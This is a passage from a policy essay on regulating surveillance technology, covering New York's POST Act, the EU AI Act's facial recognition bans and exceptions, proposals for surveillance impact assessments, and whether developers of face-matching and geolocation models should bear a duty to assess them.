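New York City's POST Act of 2020 requires the police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology and to invite comments, but gives the city council no vote. The department published 36 draft policies in January 2021. The city's inspector general for the police later found that the department had largely met the wording of the law, but that its policies were so general that readers could learn little from them. Some grouped several tools together. The police covered a new robot dog under an existing camera policy, much as ICE covered Mobile Fortify with assessments of older systems.

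Outsiders have done more when the documents were fuller. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft used Seattle's disclosures for a 2019 study of the ordinance and found that city employees sometimes did not recognise that a tool they were reporting relied on machine learning. An assessor who does not know that a tool's outputs are statistical guesses will not ask how often they are wrong. Seattle learned of this problem because researchers could read its disclosures.

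Published documents also help people who want to sue or campaign, as the Essex equality assessment did. But in each of these cases, somebody had the time and skill to read closely. Few people outside a handful of campaign groups, universities and newspapers do, and those who do tend to follow police tools in large cities. If the hypothetical shop published its DPIA, it might attract no readers from these groups or anywhere else. It would be more useful to the next shop considering the same supplier, which could see the error rates before signing.

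Organisations rarely publish their impact assessments by choice. Even among the EU's institutions, which are public bodies whose regulator asks about publication, only 8 told the EDPS that they had a policy of publishing their DPIAs.

### Bans, and the assessments inside their exceptions

The EU AI Act's bans are the newest of these tools and the least tested. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or camera footage. The ban covers both selling and using such systems, with no exceptions for police. It is one of the few rules anywhere that can stop a surveillance-enabling capability during development, and it requires no assessment. If the ban had existed in 2017 and had applied to Clearview, the company's business model would have been unlawful from the start.

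The ban covers only untargeted collection of pictures, so a tool that gathers pictures of one named person falls outside it. It does not cover collecting voices or written posts, so it does not address the unmasking of pseudonymous writers. Its wording is also aimed at systems that build a database, and it is less clear how the ban applies to someone who only searches a finished one.

The ban on live facial recognition works differently because its exceptions require assessments. Police may use it in a public place only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes punishable by at least four years in prison. The member state must first pass a law allowing it. The force must then complete the fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system, and obtain a binding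 decision from a court or an independent authority that this particular use is necessary and proportionate. The use must be limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency the force may start using the system before it has a decision, but must apply for one within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the force must stop and delete everything it gathered.

An assessment written for this procedure goes to someone who can refuse permission. It also addresses a narrow question, because the force must name its target. The Act does not apply to British police, whose watchlists can include anyone wanted by the courts. Under the EU rules, they could not scan a high street for people wanted for shoplifting, however accurate their cameras or well written their DPIA.

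The ban has two gaps. It applies only to use by or for the police, so a company may still develop and sell live systems in the EU, and a shop's cameras fall under the GDPR instead. It also covers only live identification. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament restricted Pride events and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Digital rights groups argued that this breached the Act, but a government could answer that officers submit still images for later comparison. Budapest Pride went ahead in June, and the police then announced that they would not pursue those who attended, which left the question unresolved. The Act will require authorisation for retrospective searches for a particular suspect, but only from December 2027.

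### Three proposals for earlier or broader assessment

David Wright and Charles Raab proposed a "surveillance impact assessment" in 2012 because they thought privacy impact assessments were too narrow. Theirs has four steps, starting with individual privacy, then adding people's other freedoms and relationships, the effects on groups, and finally the effects on society and its political system. Cameras that discourage people from demonstrating would be considered at the last step. The effects become harder to measure at each step, and the organisation still does the assessing, so a police force would probably give a reassuring account of its own effects on democracy.

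In *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015), the American law professor A. Michael Froomkin took the environmental comparison further. He argued that watching a crowd harms people who never agreed to it, much as factory smoke does. He proposed "privacy impact notices", which would require anyone planning mass surveillance in or through public spaces, including companies, to disclose their plans before starting. The notices would force some analysis and give the public something to debate. They would have made Project NOLA explain its surveillance, which no New Orleans rule did. Froomkin offered them as a first step. New York's experience with its policies suggests that the notices would need prescribed contents, including numbers, or companies would fill them with generalities.

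The proposal closest to a duty on developers is the model law for facial recognition that Nicholas Davis, Lauren Perry and Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney published in 2022. Both the developer and the deployer must complete an assessment, register it with the regulator and make it public. The developer rates the risk of the uses it intends and those it can reasonably foresee, and the deployer starts from that document and adds details of its own site. The rating depends on factors such as where the system will operate, how well it performs, what decisions follow from it, and whether people can freely refuse. The highest-risk uses are unlawful unless an exception applies, and police need a court's authorisation for some of them. Outsiders can challenge a rating, and the regulator can overrule it.

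This would solve much of the problem. The supplier in the Metro inquiry who did not understand his own product would have had to get the assessment from whoever built it, or could not have sold it. Australia does not appear to have enacted the model law, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice. The law also covers only facial recognition, which is the easiest case because the product's purpose is obvious.

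### Would a duty on developers survive its details?

A wider rule would first have to define the capability. A definition based on the developer's purpose misses general assistants, which were not built to locate people, while one based on function covers too much. For example, San Francisco's ban turned out to cover the city's own iPhones, which unlock by recognising a face, and the supervisors had to amend it within months.

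The remaining possibility is to define the covered models by performance. Suppose the law applied to any model that could place 25 percent of ordinary outdoor photographs within a kilometre. In the tests above, Gemini 3 Flash reached 26 percent on one set of photographs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 24 percent on another. The law would have covered only the first model, though nobody would call the second safer. A regulator would have to choose one test, keep its photographs secret so that developers could not train on them, and renew it every year or so. This is feasible, and examination boards already work this way, but a law passed once could not keep the test up to date.

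Thresholds based on training computation would miss face-recognition models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A widely used design of face-matching network needs about 24 billion operations to process one photograph, and about three times as many per photograph in training. Training it on 42 million photographs, the size of one well-known training set, with 20 passes through the set, would take roughly 6 × 10^19 operations. The resulting model could name strangers in the street, yet it would be more than 100,000 times below the threshold. Revenue thresholds would fail as well, since Clearview was a tiny company when it built its database. A threshold based on the number of people affected makes more sense, whether they are faces in a collection or passers-by per day. China already requires organisations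 to register once they reach 100,000 people.

Developers will object that an assessment exposes trade secrets, as South Wales Police's supplier did over its training data. This objection is weak for face recognition, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already tests face-matching software for free for developers from around the world. Developers submit compiled programs and don't have to hand over training data or source code. The institute runs the programs on images the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates, including differences between demographic groups. A law could make that test compulsory and keep the rest of the assessment confidential to the regulator. No equivalent official test seems to exist for software that works out where a photograph was taken or who is behind a pseudonym, so someone would have to build one.

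The law can regulate foreign vendors through their domestic buyers. If it forbids shops and police forces from buying unassessed products, as the AI Act in effect will, vendors such as Corsight and NEC must comply or lose the sale. It has much less power over a foreign website that people use directly. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, began in Poland and later moved its registration to the Seychelles. A regulator can order payment firms and internet providers to cut off such a service, but it is then enforcing a ban rather than an assessment requirement.

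Openly published models are the hardest case, because an assessment can make a difference only before release. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they fall under its bans, its high-risk category or its transparency rules. The exemption is defensible because researchers who examine face recognition for bias rely on free models, and a university group cannot commission a full study before sharing its code. A workable compromise might be to exempt research code but ask anyone who publishes a finished, high-performing face matcher for a test result, though this would not stop a determined publisher abroad.

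The cost to small firms depends on who pays for testing. If a proper test of a shop's software costs €60,000 and the supplier spreads that across 200 customers, each pays €300. If every shop had to establish the error rates itself, the total would be €12 million, and in practice no shop would do it. Requiring developers to test would therefore save money overall for products with many buyers. But a start-up with three customers would have to charge each of them €20,000 to cover the same test, which may put it out of business. Free public testing would remove most of that burden, and governments could fund it for a small fraction of what they spend on the cameras.

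### Why some want less assessment, and others want none

The case for lighter duties rests on evidence that many assessments change little. If a form does not alter the product, the time spent on it is wasted, and small firms lose proportionately more. There is some evidence that privacy law as a whole burdens firms. Rebecca Janßen and three other economists estimated in 2022 that the GDPR had driven about a third of available apps out of Google's store and halved launches of new ones. They could not separate the effect of impact assessments from that of the rest of the regulation, and removing some of those apps may have been justified. Still, the results so far make it hard to defend a duty as broad as Quebec's, which also covers bakeries' order software.

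The other drawback is delay. Metro gave notice in September 2024 and received an answer on necessity 19 months later. If the C$30 million in thefts covers all 1,638 of Metro's shops and pharmacies, the average is about C$18,000 a year for each. For ten average stores over 19 months, the loss comes to about C$290,000, assuming facial recognition would have prevented every theft. Metro presumably picked stores with worse problems, so the loss may be several times higher. That is a real loss, but a tolerable one for a group of Metro's size, and the question of necessity was answered before anyone's face was in the system. The same delay would be much harder to justify for a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner and stores the template only on the device. Exempting such products would be sensible and would free regulators to look at the others.

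Critics who favour a ban object that assessment makes surveillance respectable. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger argued in 2018 that facial recognition was so suited to oppression that ordinary safeguards could not contain it, and that it should be banned. On this view, assessment forms lead towards conditions on use, such as retention periods, signs and thresholds, and an organisation that answers every question feels entitled to proceed. The record gives this view some support. Metro moved from a ban to a finding of necessity by narrowing its plan, and the Met won in court because of its written safeguards. The EDPB and the EDPS, whose system relies on assessments, called jointly in 2021 for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public places. EU lawmakers chose a narrower ban with exceptions.

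However, critics who want bans have relied heavily on official paperwork for evidence, as in Essex and over Mobile Fortify. Bans are also vulnerable to the next election, as San Francisco showed, and a mistake in defining the technology does more harm in a ban than in a paperwork requirement. The case for a ban is strongest for live scanning of crowds, where the main harm occurs when the system works as intended, so lower error rates cannot prevent it. For that use, the EU's approach of banning the practice by default and making police justify each exception to a judge seems better than any DPIA.

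A ban would not work for every capability. A legislature can forbid Clearview's scraping because the company could have chosen not to do it. An assistant's ability to work out where a photograph was taken is harder to remove without affecting its other abilities, and a ban on using it against strangers would apply to users whom nobody can monitor. For such models, the rule would have to bind the developer, which would again mean some form of duty to assess.
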